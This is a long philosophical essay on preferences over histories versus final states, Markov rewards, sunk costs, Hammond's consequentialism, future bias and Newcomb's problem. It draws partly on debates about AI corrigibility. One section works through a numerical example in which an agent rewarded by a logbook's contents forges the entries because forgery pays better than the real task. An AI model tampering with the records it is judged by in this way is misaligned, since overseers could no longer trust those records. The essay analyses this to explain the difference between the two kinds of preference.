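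### Preferences about other universes

Some preferences may extend beyond the agent's own universe. One objection to utility functions over histories is that they cannot capture a wish to influence decisions in a separate universe, or a preference about how much weight different realities have. A function could assign high utility to every history in which the agent acts on the wish, but the objector felt that this left out something important, because the function would be about events in the agent's universe and the wish is about events in another.

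A defender of utility functions replied that the ranking would still reflect the wish. Suppose an agent's utility function gives high numbers to histories in which philosophers argue for caring about other universes, even when their discussions have no further effects. It would be perverse to insist that this agent cares only about its own universe. The defender admitted that a function can fit all the agent's choices without fully expressing its values, but thought that little would usually be lost.

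The objection does show that the history of one universe is too narrow a domain for some agents. Let E₁ be the history of our universe and E₂ the history of another. If an agent cares about E₂ for its own sake, it may prefer one pair ⟨E₁, E₂⟩ to another with the same E₁, and no function of E₁ alone can represent that preference. A function of Dai's lists of histories can, and so can a function of whole worlds, provided that a world includes everything there is and not only the agent's own universe.

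*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* discusses the view that all possible worlds are real and that the probability of a world measures how much one cares about it. On that view, a decision cannot settle which world is real. The 2025 commenter may have wanted to allow for something like this, since the comment asks which worlds the agent would like to be "more real".

The two views can recommend the same choices. In an expected-utility calculation, a world with weight 0.2 and utility 10 contributes 2 to the total whether 0.2 is the chance that the world is real or the share of the agent's concern that goes to that world. According to the post, the weights seem arbitrary if they only measure concern, and the other interpretations of probability it considers have a similar problem. The whole-world view of preferences doesn't require settling what the weights mean, as long as the agent has some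 way to weigh the worlds.

### Which utility function?

If preferences can be about whole worlds, an agent could have any of a vast range of them, so anyone who wants to predict the agent has to say which ones it would have. Byrnes made this point in the 2025 thread, and it comes up again with the coherence arguments.

The commenter accepted that an AI could have preferences that aren't about the far future, but objected that Byrnes had only said this was possible and had not written down a utility function with the properties he wanted. The commenter thought such a function might be very complex. A trained AI has to contain some mechanism that pursues its goals, and the commenter expected simple goals to be more likely than complicated ones. Byrnes agreed that he had not written down such a function.

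They also disagreed about how to describe the agent's thinking. Byrnes usually speaks of desires, and he pictures an AI that imagines a plan and then has a learned reaction to it, favourable or not. The commenter thought that this made the AI's choices harder to predict, and that smarter minds would rely more on working out what an action would change. The commenter argued from personal experience that people tend to react about as strongly to a small disaster as to a huge one, and described trying to correct for this with explicit calculations. This argument is about how an agent evaluates outcomes, and both methods could evaluate whole histories.

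Dai acknowledged the same gap in 2009, writing that faithfully translating someone's preferences about the physical universe into preferences about a program was a major open problem. One reader of the post explained that this was so difficult because nobody can state their preferences completely, even though people use them all the time. The preferences are too large and are spread through the structure of the mind. A computer could work with a complete statement, but no programmer can type one in.

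Worlds also contain the agent that is ranking them, which can make some preferences impossible to satisfy. The reader who defended "the purest form of consequentialism" raised this problem in 2021. Suppose an AI ranks highest a history in which it runs a simple program called tit-for-tat, which copies whatever the other player did last. If the AI compares many strategies and then chooses to play tit-for-tat, it is running a different program from tit-for-tat, so the history it prefers has not come about. The reader suggested that the agent rank histories as they appear from its own position, leaving out its inner workings. This avoids the contradiction, but the agent's preferences are then no longer about whole worlds.

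Jeremy Gillen offered the most practical way to narrow down which utility functions an agent could have. With people, we can use what they say they want, what we know of ourselves and what people are generally like. With an advanced AI, he suggested starting from the fact that it is useful for some set of tasks and can overcome a wide range of obstacles. This rules out many utility functions, including those of an AI that only wants to wiggle its arm. An AI that can reliably get bridges built presumably has some preference that favours finished bridges.

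Gillen's method helps less in telling whether the past matters to the AI. One AI might want only the finished bridge, while another might also want the builders to have agreed to every change in the plans, and give up a bridge now and then when they refuse. If the builders nearly always agree, the two AIs will finish almost the same number of bridges, and we won't be able to tell from their usefulness which one cares about how the bridges were built.

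## Whether preferences over histories can be rewritten as preferences over states

Suppose the builders sign every change to the bridge plans, and the signatures are in a drawer when the bridge is finished. An AI that cares about consent would then apparently need only a preference about the final state, namely that it contain a bridge and a drawer full of signatures. A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* asked Byrnes how far a preference over trajectories can be distinguished, in general, from a preference over future states that include a memory of the trajectory. If the two can't be distinguished, the two views differ only in notation.

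### Putting a record in the state

The states in the four-step model carry no record of earlier ones. Now let each state include a list of the states before it. The x at the end of On, x, x, x becomes a different final state from the x at the end of On, y, y, x, and the three final states become nine, one for each history. For any utility function U over histories, we can define a function V over the new final states:

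V(the final state whose record is h) = U(h).

Each final state has the same probability as the history it records, so U and V give every plan the same expected value and lead to the same choices. No function of the three original states could express "at least two steps in x", but V does so by giving 1 to the four records that list two or more steps in x and 0 to the other five.

For this preference, a counter that reads 0, 1 or "2 or more" is enough, and a full list is unnecessary. The counter produces only six final states: off, x with two possible readings, and y with three.

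Another commenter on the post pointed out that the distinction also depends on how finely one divides time. Someone planning a school day may treat each lesson as a single state and the order of lessons as the trajectory, but a teacher planning a single lesson would divide it further. If the last "moment" in Ana's story is the whole weekend, asking for the ladder is part of the final state. Byrnes can answer that his definition depends on where the course of action ends, not on how finely time is divided.

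### The argument from reversible physics

The state of the real world may already contain a complete record of its history. Byrnes himself wrote that if the laws of physics are reversible, a ranking of states of the world at midnight on 1 January 2050 is equivalent to a ranking of histories up to that time.

Let f be the law that takes the state at one moment to the state at the next. The law is reversible if no two states lead to the same next state. A final state s then has only one possible predecessor, f⁻¹(s), which also has only one, and so on back to the beginning. The final state therefore determines the whole history h(s), so we can set V(s) = U(h(s)).

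The four-step model is not reversible, because a final x can follow either x or y. Ana's story isn't reversible either, because I stipulated that no trace of her asking survives. Under reversible laws, some trace would have to survive. The sound of her question would have moved the air, and on Sunday evening the molecules would still be in slightly different places than if she had kept quiet.

The argument needs the exact state of everything, including the sunlight that bounced off Ana on Saturday and is now far beyond Neptune. It also needs physical laws under which the present state determines every earlier one. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a measurement is a random event after which the earlier state can't be recovered, and if one of those is correct, the argument fails. The commenter who discussed school days added that our universe has no single clock, so "the state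 of the world at one moment" has to be defined carefully. This problem seems less serious, since physicists can usually choose a way to divide spacetime into moments.

The reader who called preferences over histories "the purest form of consequentialism" proposed a related trick, which gives a state 0 if it appears in a highly ranked history and −1 if it doesn't. This relies on reversibility too. In the four-step model, x and y can each end a history with at least two steps in x, so both get 0, and the agent would be content with On, y, y, y. The reader thought that even where the trick works, it works by making one kind of agent imitate another.

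### What the rewriting costs

Byrnes called the equivalence an irrelevant technicality. His reasons are clearest with an ordinary logbook that lists every event as it happens. If an AI cares about what the logbook will contain and can hack it, Byrnes expects the AI to do so. If nobody can tamper with the logbook, he thinks it is more helpful to say that the AI has preferences over histories and that the logbook is a detail of how its designers gave it those preferences.

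Suppose the four-step agent gets a utility of 1 if the logbook shows at least two steps in x. It loses 0.2 for each step it spends in x and 0.1 for forging the entries. Spending two steps in x gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while forging gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent forges. An agent that values the steps themselves would get −0.1 from forging, so the two utility functions agree only while the logbook is accurate.

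The commenter who suggested the logbook thought that wholesale forgery was impossible in practice, because nobody could secretly alter all the records in the world. But an agent has to alter only the records that its utility function depends on. Its designers could include more records, which would make forgery harder but the function longer. If the function depended on the exact state of the world, no forgery would succeed, because forging a record would change that state too, but nobody could read such a detailed record.

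The function may also become very complex. Byrnes considers an AI that prefers to tell the truth right now. Rewritten for a later state, this becomes an "unfathomably complicated preference over the microscopic configuration of atoms". That description fits any function that works directly from the positions of the atoms. A shorter function runs the laws of physics backwards from the later state and checks whether the AI told the truth. It is only as long as the laws plus the original preference. But it reconstructs the history and then evaluates it, and no computer could do the reconstruction for the real world.

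Another problem is that V must distinguish between futures that look the same to everyone. If Ana's neighbour cares whether she asked, V has to give different values to two Sunday evenings that nobody could tell apart using testimony, diaries or camera footage. V would also be extremely sensitive to small changes. If a few molecules were in different places on the evening after Ana asked, running the laws backwards might lead to a past in which she didn't ask, or to one that makes no sense. So the only practical way to bring about a final state with a high V is to get Ana to ask.

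### Whether only present traces matter

Some people would say that exact states are unnecessary because nobody cares about the past itself. In one forum discussion, a participant preferred $100 they had earned to $100 from a gift, and the gift to $100 they had stolen. Another participant doubted that this was a preference about history. In the second participant's view, the first liked remembering honest work and having others remember it, and those memories exist in the present. To show otherwise, the first participant would need a case where the theft still mattered even after someone had rearranged the world into exactly the state that honest work would have produced.

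The doubter also argued more generally that our decisions can depend only on our present memories and surroundings, because everything we know about the past comes from them. For every agent that cares about history, there must therefore be another that doesn't and makes all the same decisions. The first participant replied that this only shows that people can be fooled. After a perfect deception, they will act as if they had got what they wanted, even though they haven't.

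The reply is right. Our decisions about the future also depend only on what we now expect, but it doesn't follow that we want only pleasant expectations. An agent that cares about the past and one that cares only about its traces will also sometimes decide differently. Suppose someone can either earn $100 or steal it, and a technician will edit every memory and record after the theft so that the two final states match. If the theft is slightly less work, an agent that cares only about traces will steal. Someone who cares about earning the money will refuse, and no utility function over those final states can explain the refusal, because any such function assigns both options the same value. Adding a dislike of agreeing to a theft doesn't help, because that feeling occurs during the course of action and the technician will erase it too.

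Byrnes has a similar example, in which Sally, who is trying to save the rainforest, turns down a machine that would make her believe she had already saved it. She wants more than the belief, but a preference about the future could explain her choice, since the machine would leave the rainforest in danger. The edited theft is a better test because it makes everything afterwards the same.

### What rewards can express

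This question has a formal version in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and later rewards usually count for less. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest step, meaning the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Like the additive preferences in the four-step model, preferences that fit a Markov reward fall between preferences over final states and preferences over histories in general.

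Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must choose rewards that will get a learner, Bob, to do it. Alice's task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should earn more than any other policy
- a partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs uncompared
- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that reach a nearer target within twenty".

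"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that, for each form of task it considers, some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. If the state is only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others.

Their proof uses a smaller case. Bob passes through two states and chooses action a or b in each, and Alice wants him to use each action once. Let a and b earn p and q in the first state, and m and n in the second, after any discount. The four trajectories then earn:

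| Actions | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | yes | p + n |
| b, then a | yes | q + m |
| a, then a | no | p + m |
| b, then b | no | q + n |

The two acceptable rows and the other two rows each add up to p + q + m + n. The acceptable trajectories therefore can't both earn more than both of the others, whatever numbers Alice picks. Abel and colleagues explain that a Markov reward cannot make the best action in one state depend on which action Bob chose in the other. An additive utility function could not represent "at least two steps in x" for much the same reason.

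The obstacle disappears if the second state includes a record of Bob's first action, because Alice can then give him a reward of 1 for choosing a different action and 0 for repeating it.

But a record doesn't help with every task in the paper. In another example, Alice accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs from it only in a state Bob never reaches. The two policies produce the same history, so Alice's preference is not a preference over histories. The same is true of the neighbour's preference about what Ana would have done if he had refused.

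The researchers also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each setting, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable Markov reward. This was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Since the tasks were random and the environments tiny, we can't infer how often the tasks people care about would lack such a reward.

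Abel and colleagues left out rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that learning becomes difficult. They also asked whether allowing such rewards would mean changing the state space, which would again rewrite preferences over histories as preferences over states.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over histories instead. If those preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, they have a utility function u, and a suitable reward always exists. When event t follows history h, the reward is the resulting change in utility:

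r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

The rewards along a history add up to its utility, apart from a constant. For "at least two steps in x", the history On, x, y, x earns its only reward, 1, at the last step. The drawback is that calculating the reward may require a complete memory of what has happened. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which makes the utility function fit

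u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. An early event can add a fixed amount and make what follows count for less, but it can't create a preference between two continuations that are equally good on their own. "At least two steps in x" violates this condition. The continuations x, y and y, y are both worth 0 on their own, but after an earlier x the first is worth 1 and the second is still worth 0.

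Many preferences need much less than a complete memory. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states and updates its state as events occur. The reward depends on that state and the latest event. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), such a machine can be seen as keeping enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. In the paper's mining example, the agent finds platinum or gold but gets its reward only at the marketplace, so the machine must record which metal the agent found. "At least two steps in x" needs three internal states, for none, one, and two or more.

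This compression is useful in practice. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) notes that dependence on an unlimited history can prevent efficient learning, while a reward machine stores the relevant past compactly. However, finite machines cannot represent some simple preferences. Suppose an agent runs for an unlimited time and wants a reward whenever it has taken equally many steps in x and y. It needs a tally with no upper limit, which no finite machine has.

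Other preferences need something besides memory. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a single Markov reward cannot express most tasks with several objectives, most tasks that involve attitudes to risk, or most "modal" tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. Adding a record of past events would not generally be enough for modal tasks, because the record would not determine what else could have happened.

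### Which functions are natural

The suspicion about notation is therefore correct if the final state contains a full record of the past, or if the state is specified exactly and the laws are reversible. Any utility function over histories is then also one over final states. But almost any agent then fits the definition of a pure consequentialist. Ana's neighbour would fit it even if he cared only about whether she asked, because his preference would correspond to some function of the exact state of the world on Sunday evening. To say anything useful about how such agents behave, Byrnes has to mean preferences that are fairly simple in terms of ordinary features of the final state, such as how many paperclips exist.

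So the important difference is mostly about which functions are simple or natural, not about their domain. The domain still matters whenever the states leave things out, as they do in any model that a person or computer can use. Alice couldn't express her task by assigning different numbers to the states she had. She had to add Bob's first action to the state, which meant deciding beforehand which part of the past to record.

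## Whether a fixed past can matter to a choice

Someone who refuses the edited theft does so before the theft happens, so the event she cares about still depends on her. But many preferences about the past concern events that ended before the agent had a choice to make. To see whether such preferences can affect what an agent does, suppose it has no influence of any kind over the past. Nothing it does causes earlier events. Nobody predicted its choice either, so its choice would give us no evidence about earlier events.

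### When the past cancels

Let p be what happened before the choice and s what happens from the choice onwards. The agent may be unsure of both. Suppose its utility function is a past part plus a future part:

U(p, s) = g(p) + f(s).

The expected utility of an act a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(p) × g(p) + Σ P(s | a) × f(s),

where the sums cover the possible pasts and the possible futures. The act makes no difference to the probability of any past, so the sum on the left is the same for every act. When the agent compares a with another act b, that sum cancels:

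EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ P(s | a) × f(s) − Σ P(s | b) × f(s).

The agent may care a great deal about its past, but it chooses as it would if g were zero everywhere. The past can still matter as evidence about the future, as the vaccination did to the woman who cared only about her health, but that evidence affects the choice through P(s | a), not through g.

The result depends on utility being additive over time. It doesn't hold for the agent in the four-step model that wants to spend at least two steps in x, because how much that agent gains from being in x at step 4 depends on its earlier choices.

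Some interactions between the past and the future still don't affect the choice. For example, a past war might double the value of everything that follows, including peace. If the agent has the same acts available with the same results, the best act is the same as it would have been without the war. The past changes what the agent does only if it changes the order in which the agent ranks its options.

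### A promise that leaves no trace

Ben thinks he may have promised his aunt, shortly before she died, to read a poem beside a lake on her birthday. Nobody else would know whether he did. Reading the poem would mean a cold, tedious hour, which he values at −2. If he made the promise, he values keeping it at 5. By next week he will have forgotten the matter, and no trace of any promise or reading will remain.

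| | He promised | He did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| He reads the poem | 5 − 2 = 3 | −2 |
| He stays at home | 0 | 0 |

If q is the probability that Ben promised, the expected utility of reading is 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2. This is above zero when q is more than 0.4, so Ben goes to the lake if he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he promised and stays at home if he thinks the chance is 30 per cent. Next week's state is the same in all four cells of the table. An agent that cared only about that state would be indifferent, and one that also minded the cold hour would stay at home however sure it was of the promise.

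Ben's preference also gives him a reason to find out whether he promised. At q = 0.5, going to the lake has an expected utility of 0.5. If he could learn the truth first, he would go only if he had promised, for an average of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. He should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1 unit of utility for a reliable answer, even though he would learn nothing from it about what will happen to him or anyone else.

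The table treats a kept promise as good. We could instead treat a broken one as bad, which seems closer to what most people think. In *The Shape of History*, Masny endorses a view he finds in Larry Temkin and Derek Parfit, that breaking a promise is bad in itself, even if nothing bad follows. Suppose a broken promise is worth −5 and a kept one adds nothing.

| | He promised | He did not promise |
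|---|---|---|
| He reads the poem | −2 | −2 |
| He stays at home | −5 | 0 |

Reading is still better than staying at home by 3 if he promised and worse by 2 if he didn't, so the threshold is still 0.4. The two tables differ only in the "He promised" column, where every number in this one is 5 lower. That part of the utility function depends only on the past, so it cancels when he compares the two options.

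It would not have cancelled while his aunt was alive. Making and keeping the promise would have gained Ben 3 on the earlier table and lost him 2 on the later one. Masny remarks that nobody seems to have a moral reason to make a promise just because they could keep it, which favours the later table. But we could not tell which table describes Ben from anything he does after his aunt's death.

### Outcomes that include how they came about

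A classic utilitarian would say that Ben has made a mistake, because the promise is over and the reading benefits nobody. But Ben's choice fits much of ordinary morality. Political philosophers, following Robert Nozick, distinguish end-state principles of justice, which depend only on who holds what, from historical principles, which depend on how they came to hold it. A judge who applies a historical principle will order a family to return a field if their grandfather stole it, and will let them keep it if he bought it. The two cases may look identical today except for the evidence in the land registry.

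Whether a theory that judges acts by outcomes can accommodate such principles depends on what an outcome may include. The economist Amartya Sen thought outcomes should include the value of actions and the disvalue of violated rights. He considered this broader view helpful and even essential, but thought that judging acts entirely by outcomes would still differ from judging them partly by duties.

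The economist Peter Hammond disagrees. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), he claims that whenever a moral assessment depends on something the description of the outcome leaves out, we can expand the set of possible consequences to include it.

Suppose Ben could keep two strangers from breaking their promises by breaking his own. If everyone values each broken promise at −5, he should break his, since −5 is better than −10. Many people would say he should keep his promise. Their view can still be represented as a ranking of outcomes if Ben counts his own broken promise as −15, and Hammond allows the value of a consequence to depend on who is valuing it. Sen had also complained that the usual idea of a consequence took too little account of who does what.

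Hammond accepts that this makes consequentialism a tautology until someone says which consequences count, and he would rather argue about which ones do. That seems more useful in Ben's case, since Ben and the utilitarian disagree about whether an old promise matters, and both can accept that outcomes decide what to do.

### Sunk costs

One way to let the past matter to a choice is to honour what economists call a sunk cost, a cost that someone has already paid and cannot recover. To honour it is to treat it as a reason to carry on. Steele (1996), who defends the orthodox doctrine against Nozick, explains that the cost of an action is whatever one gives up by taking it. Only avoidable costs should therefore count, and these must lie in the future.

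*Sunk Costs* (Brian 2004), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, gives a baseball example. The Boston Red Sox kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear that he would not justify his $5 million salary. The team had to pay him whether he played or not, so the salary belongs in g and cancels. The decision should have depended only on whether he or his replacement would help win more games.

According to *The sunk cost fallacy is actually not always a fallacy* (2020), the philosopher Thomas Kelly's *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) challenged the conventional wisdom that people often give weight to sunk costs and that doing so at all is irrational. Kelly argued that the value of a past action depends partly on what happens later, so a present action can sometimes redeem it. In one of his examples, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor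 sunk costs?* (2004), other people have made great sacrifices for something valuable, and one might prefer that those sacrifices not be in vain.

This preference has the same structure as Ben's. Suppose several volunteers died building a town's mountain rescue station, and finishing it would cost 10. The town values the station at 8 and places a further value of 3 on the volunteers not having died for nothing. Finishing it has a net value of 8 + 3 − 10 = 1, so the town should finish. If nobody had died, the net value would be 8 − 10 = −2, and the town should stop.

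The example is much narrower than the behaviour economists warn against. If the town had lost the same amount in a warehouse fire, there would be no sacrifice to redeem, however large the loss. The station must also be likely enough to work. If the chance is 90 per cent, the expected value of finishing is 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1, so even a town that cares about the volunteers should give up. Kelly's argument does little to justify the Red Sox in continuing to play Clark, since more bad play would not have made his salary any more worthwhile.

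*Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) defends similar choices while accepting the orthodox rule that caring about sunk costs is irrational. It argues that an investment is not sunk while a person can still change its significance, which is roughly what it contributes to her excellence as someone who pursues goals over time. The town should finish the station whether we describe the volunteers' sacrifice as not yet sunk, as this paper would, or as a sunk cost worth honouring, as Kelly would.

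Doody (2019) gives a more social reason for carrying on. People want others to be able to tell a plausible story about them in which their past efforts don't look like misfortunes, partly because a reputation for bad planning makes them less desirable teammates. That reason could appeal even to someone with no preferences about the past, since it concerns their future reputation. The volunteers' case is harder to explain this way if the townspeople would want to finish the station even if no outsider would ever hear of it.

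Masny discusses another case of redemption, from David Velleman's work on the value of a life. One person suffers a misfortune and learns from it, while another suffers the same misfortune and then reads the encyclopedia. Even if they are equally well off at every moment, Velleman thinks the first person's life is better, because the lesson cancels the harm of the misfortune instead of merely offsetting it. If he is right, someone choosing between the lesson and the encyclopedia would have to consider her past.

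Masny objects to extending this from one life to human history. Later generations have learned a great deal from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination, but it is implausible that this cancels what the victims suffered. The objection is convincing, but it doesn't affect the rescue station case, because the town can regard the deaths as exactly as bad as before and still think they make the station more worth finishing.

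### Branches that are out of reach

Sequential choice has a rule that only what can still happen should count, which seems to exclude preferences about the past. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, describes the rule as ignoring the history in the decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events with a consequence at the end of each path.

Hammond stated the best-known version in 1988. Two of his conditions do most of the work here:

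- Consistency: at any point in a tree, the agent should choose as it would if the part still ahead were the whole tree.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, with the same probabilities, the agent's choices should lead to the same consequences in both.

Together they imply a rule called independence. Suppose an agent will toss a coin, get a fixed prize C on tails, and choose between prizes A and B on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent can no longer get C, so by consistency it should choose between A and B as if there had never been a coin. Now suppose it must commit before the toss to either "A on heads, C on tails" or "B on heads, C on tails". It can achieve the same results as before, so by consequentialism its choice must agree with the one it would make after heads. The choice between A and B therefore doesn't depend on what C is. Hammond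 adds the conditions that the rule covers every possible decision tree and that small changes in probability don't cause sudden changes in what is acceptable, and from these he derives the whole of expected utility theory.

Ben's promise can matter to his choice even though it comes earlier in the tree, because in Hammond's theory the consequence at the end of a path includes everything ethically relevant that happened along it. If Ben promised, the consequences he can still reach are "promised and kept" and "promised and broken". If he didn't, he faces different consequences. So he can consider only what he can still reach and treat the two situations differently, as both of Hammond's conditions allow.

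Hammond makes the same point about resolutions. He writes that an earlier recommendation has no force when the time comes to act unless the agent remembers it as a resolution that matters ethically. In that case, the consequences should include whether the agent kept the resolution. The AI model Claude Opus 5 summarized Hammond's 1988 paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, and Hammond reportedly called the summary very good. According to the summary, regret, sunk costs and the decision process itself must be included in the consequences if they ought to affect the decision.

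Hammond's conditions exclude any separate role for branches the agent didn't take. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends agents for whom those branches matter. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote him as saying that a risk the agent has already borne is gone in the sense that the agent has consumed it, but that this doesn't make it irrelevant.

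A familiar example concerns fairness. Ana has one spare concert ticket, and her friends Carl and Dina want it equally. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one of them herself. No utility function over "Carl gets it" and "Dina gets it" can express this preference, because if each outcome has a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of 1 too.

The coin favours Carl, and Ana can now hand him the ticket or toss again. If she ignores the last toss, she faces the choice she began with, and since she preferred tossing then, she should toss again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so Carl never gets his ticket. Machina's approach avoids this absurdity. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* explains that he derives the agent's later preferences from its earlier ones, taking account of any risk it has borne, so that it always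 carries out its plan. Ana can now fairly give Carl the ticket because Dina had a half chance of getting it, even though that chance is gone.

Hammond's method gives the same advice in a different way. If "Carl gets the ticket after a fair toss" is worth 1 and "Carl gets it because Ana picked him" is worth 0.7, and likewise for Dina, then at the start tossing is worth 1 and picking is worth 0.7. After the toss, handing over the ticket is worth 1 and tossing again is worth no more, so Ana should stop if tossing again is even slightly inconvenient.

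So Machina and Hammond can agree about Ana, though Machina puts the forgone chance into her preferences and Hammond puts it into the consequences. For agents whose preferences over gambles are continuous and monotone, Gul and Lantto showed that each of three requirements on choices in decision trees that seem reasonable is equivalent to betweenness, the condition that a gamble between two options is never better or worse than both. Ana's preference for the toss violates betweenness in its original form but not once it is redescribed.

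The redescription does weaken Hammond's proof. His rule must cover every logically possible tree, and the proof relies on being able to construct whichever trees it needs. But "Carl gets the ticket after a fair toss" can't be the consequence at the end of a path with no toss in it. The more of the past a consequence includes, the fewer trees are possible, and the less the proof can establish about what the agent must prefer. The forgone chance also goes beyond the *history* in the strict sense, because it depends not only on the toss, which is an event, but on a fact about the *world*, that Dina would have had the ticket on tails.

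### Pain on Tuesday or Thursday

Some preferences about the past seem unable to guide any act. The standard example is Parfit's, which *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) retells with dates. A patient enters hospital on Monday. She will have either a painful four-hour operation on Tuesday or a painful two-hour operation on Thursday, and afterwards she will forget it for several days. On Wednesday she wakes up and can't tell whether she has had the longer operation.

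Parfit thought most people would hope to have already had the longer operation, preferring four hours of pain behind them to two hours ahead. On Monday, when both operations were in the future, they would have preferred the shorter one. Philosophers call this pattern future bias, the preference that pains be past and pleasures future, other things equal.

Psychologists and philosophers have since tested whether people have this bias. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?* (2023) reports that Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson found it in 2008, and that Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton confirmed it in 2021. In *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future*, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested Parfit's stronger claim that people will accept a considerably worse experience if it is already over. They found that people prefer more pain in the past to less pain in the future, and less pleasure in the future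 to more in the past, so the bias can outweigh a difference in amount.

Greene and her colleagues also found future bias about events that involve no pleasure or pain, and about what happens to other people. Several philosophers, including Parfit, had predicted that people would not show this bias when considering someone else's pain. All these findings concern what people say they prefer in imagined cases, which is the right kind of evidence for a preference they may never have a chance to act on.

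The cancellation argument explains why such a chance is hard to find. Suppose the patient counts each hour of future pain as −1 and each hour of past pain as −w. On Wednesday the longer operation counts as −4w and the shorter one as −2, so she hopes for the longer one whenever w is below 0.5. Her utility function is the sum of a past part and a future part. Nothing she does on Wednesday changes the past part, so it cancels when she compares her options. *Bias Towards the Future* notes that even if the bias is arbitrary, its arbitrariness may not seem to matter as long as the bias never affects a decision.

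Dougherty argues that it can, if the patient also dislikes risk. In his revised case, she is equally likely to have an early course, with four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or a late course, with three hours on Thursday. She is willing to accept slightly more expected pain to narrow the gap between the better and worse outcomes.

On Monday the hospital offers her a pill called Help Early. It cuts Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and adds 31 minutes if she is on the late one. This narrows the gap between the two courses from two hours to one. She takes the pill, although it raises her expected pain by a minute.

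On Wednesday, unable to remember Tuesday, she is offered another pill, Help Late. It adds 30 minutes to Thursday's pain if she is on the early course and removes 30 if she is on the late one. If she no longer cares about Tuesday's pain, the late course is now worse, because it leaves 211 minutes of pain ahead of her and the early course leaves 31. Help Late narrows that gap without raising her expected pain, so she takes it too.

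| Minutes of pain on Thursday | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| No pills | 60 | 180 |
| Help Early only | 31 | 211 |
| Both pills | 61 | 181 |

She ends up with an extra minute of pain whichever course she is on, and gains nothing in return. She could have known this on Monday. Dougherty calls such a person a "pain pump", by analogy with people whose circular preferences let a trader take their money.

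This works even if she cares somewhat about past pain. If Tuesday's 240 minutes count at a fraction w of their full weight, the gap on Wednesday is |240w − 180| minutes without Help Late and |240w − 120| with it. The pill narrows the gap whenever w is below 0.625.

A patient with no future bias avoids this by refusing Help Late. She counts Tuesday's pain in full, so on Wednesday, having taken Help Early, she compares 271 minutes of pain on the early course with 211 on the late one. Help Late would widen the gap by changing these to 301 and 181. Her refusal depends on an operation that, if it happened at all, is over. The past affects her comparison because she is averse to risk in her total pain, and how bad she finds a total is not the sum of how bad she finds its past and future parts. In this case, a person who lets a fixed past affect her choice does better than one who ignores it.

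Dougherty concludes that future bias is probably irrational. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* accepts that combining future bias with strong risk aversion is irrational, but denies that either must be irrational alone. The paper compares the combination to preferring kangaroo mince to watermelon, watermelon to chocolate cake, and chocolate cake to kangaroo mince. Each preference is harmless alone, and problems arise only when someone holds all three.

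Dougherty's argument therefore needs the extra premise that two acceptable preferences are acceptable together unless we can see clearly why they clash, as we can with the mince and the cake. It's hard to see why rationality should guarantee this. The clash between future bias and risk aversion is also fairly easy to understand, because the bias changes which outcome is worse. His later paper, *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, argues instead that a person should trade pain or pleasure against other goods at the same rate whether the experience is past or future.

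Neither side disputes that future bias can affect choices. In 2015, Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan found another way it can do so, which relies on a dislike of regret. Annie and Freddie must take turns chewing a kangaroo bone. If Freddie goes first, he will later envy Annie, whose pleasure is still to come, and wish he had gone second. If he goes second, he will never wish he had gone first, so he may accept a slightly smaller bone to go second. Without an additional preference like this, Freddie could have the same bias all his life and never act on it, and Parfit's patient would show hers only by her relief when the nurse told her the operation was over.

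## Whether a choice can be made for the sake of the past

Parfit's patient can do nothing on Wednesday about Tuesday's operation, because her acts don't cause earlier events and nobody planned the operation by predicting what she would do afterwards. If somebody had, her choice would be connected with the past, and the past part of her utility function might no longer cancel when she compares her options.

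The philosopher Michael Dummett described a chief who dances so that his men will have fought bravely, even though their fighting is already over. Dummett criticised two arguments that trying to affect the past can never be rational. But the chief seems to need to believe that his dancing can affect the past, and few people share that belief. Accurate prediction connects a choice with the past less mysteriously, because a predictor can act before the agent chooses and still take account of what the agent will do.

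### A prediction already made

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. A transparent box, A, contains $1,000. An opaque box, B, contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to leave A behind, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has already left, and the agent may take both boxes or only B.

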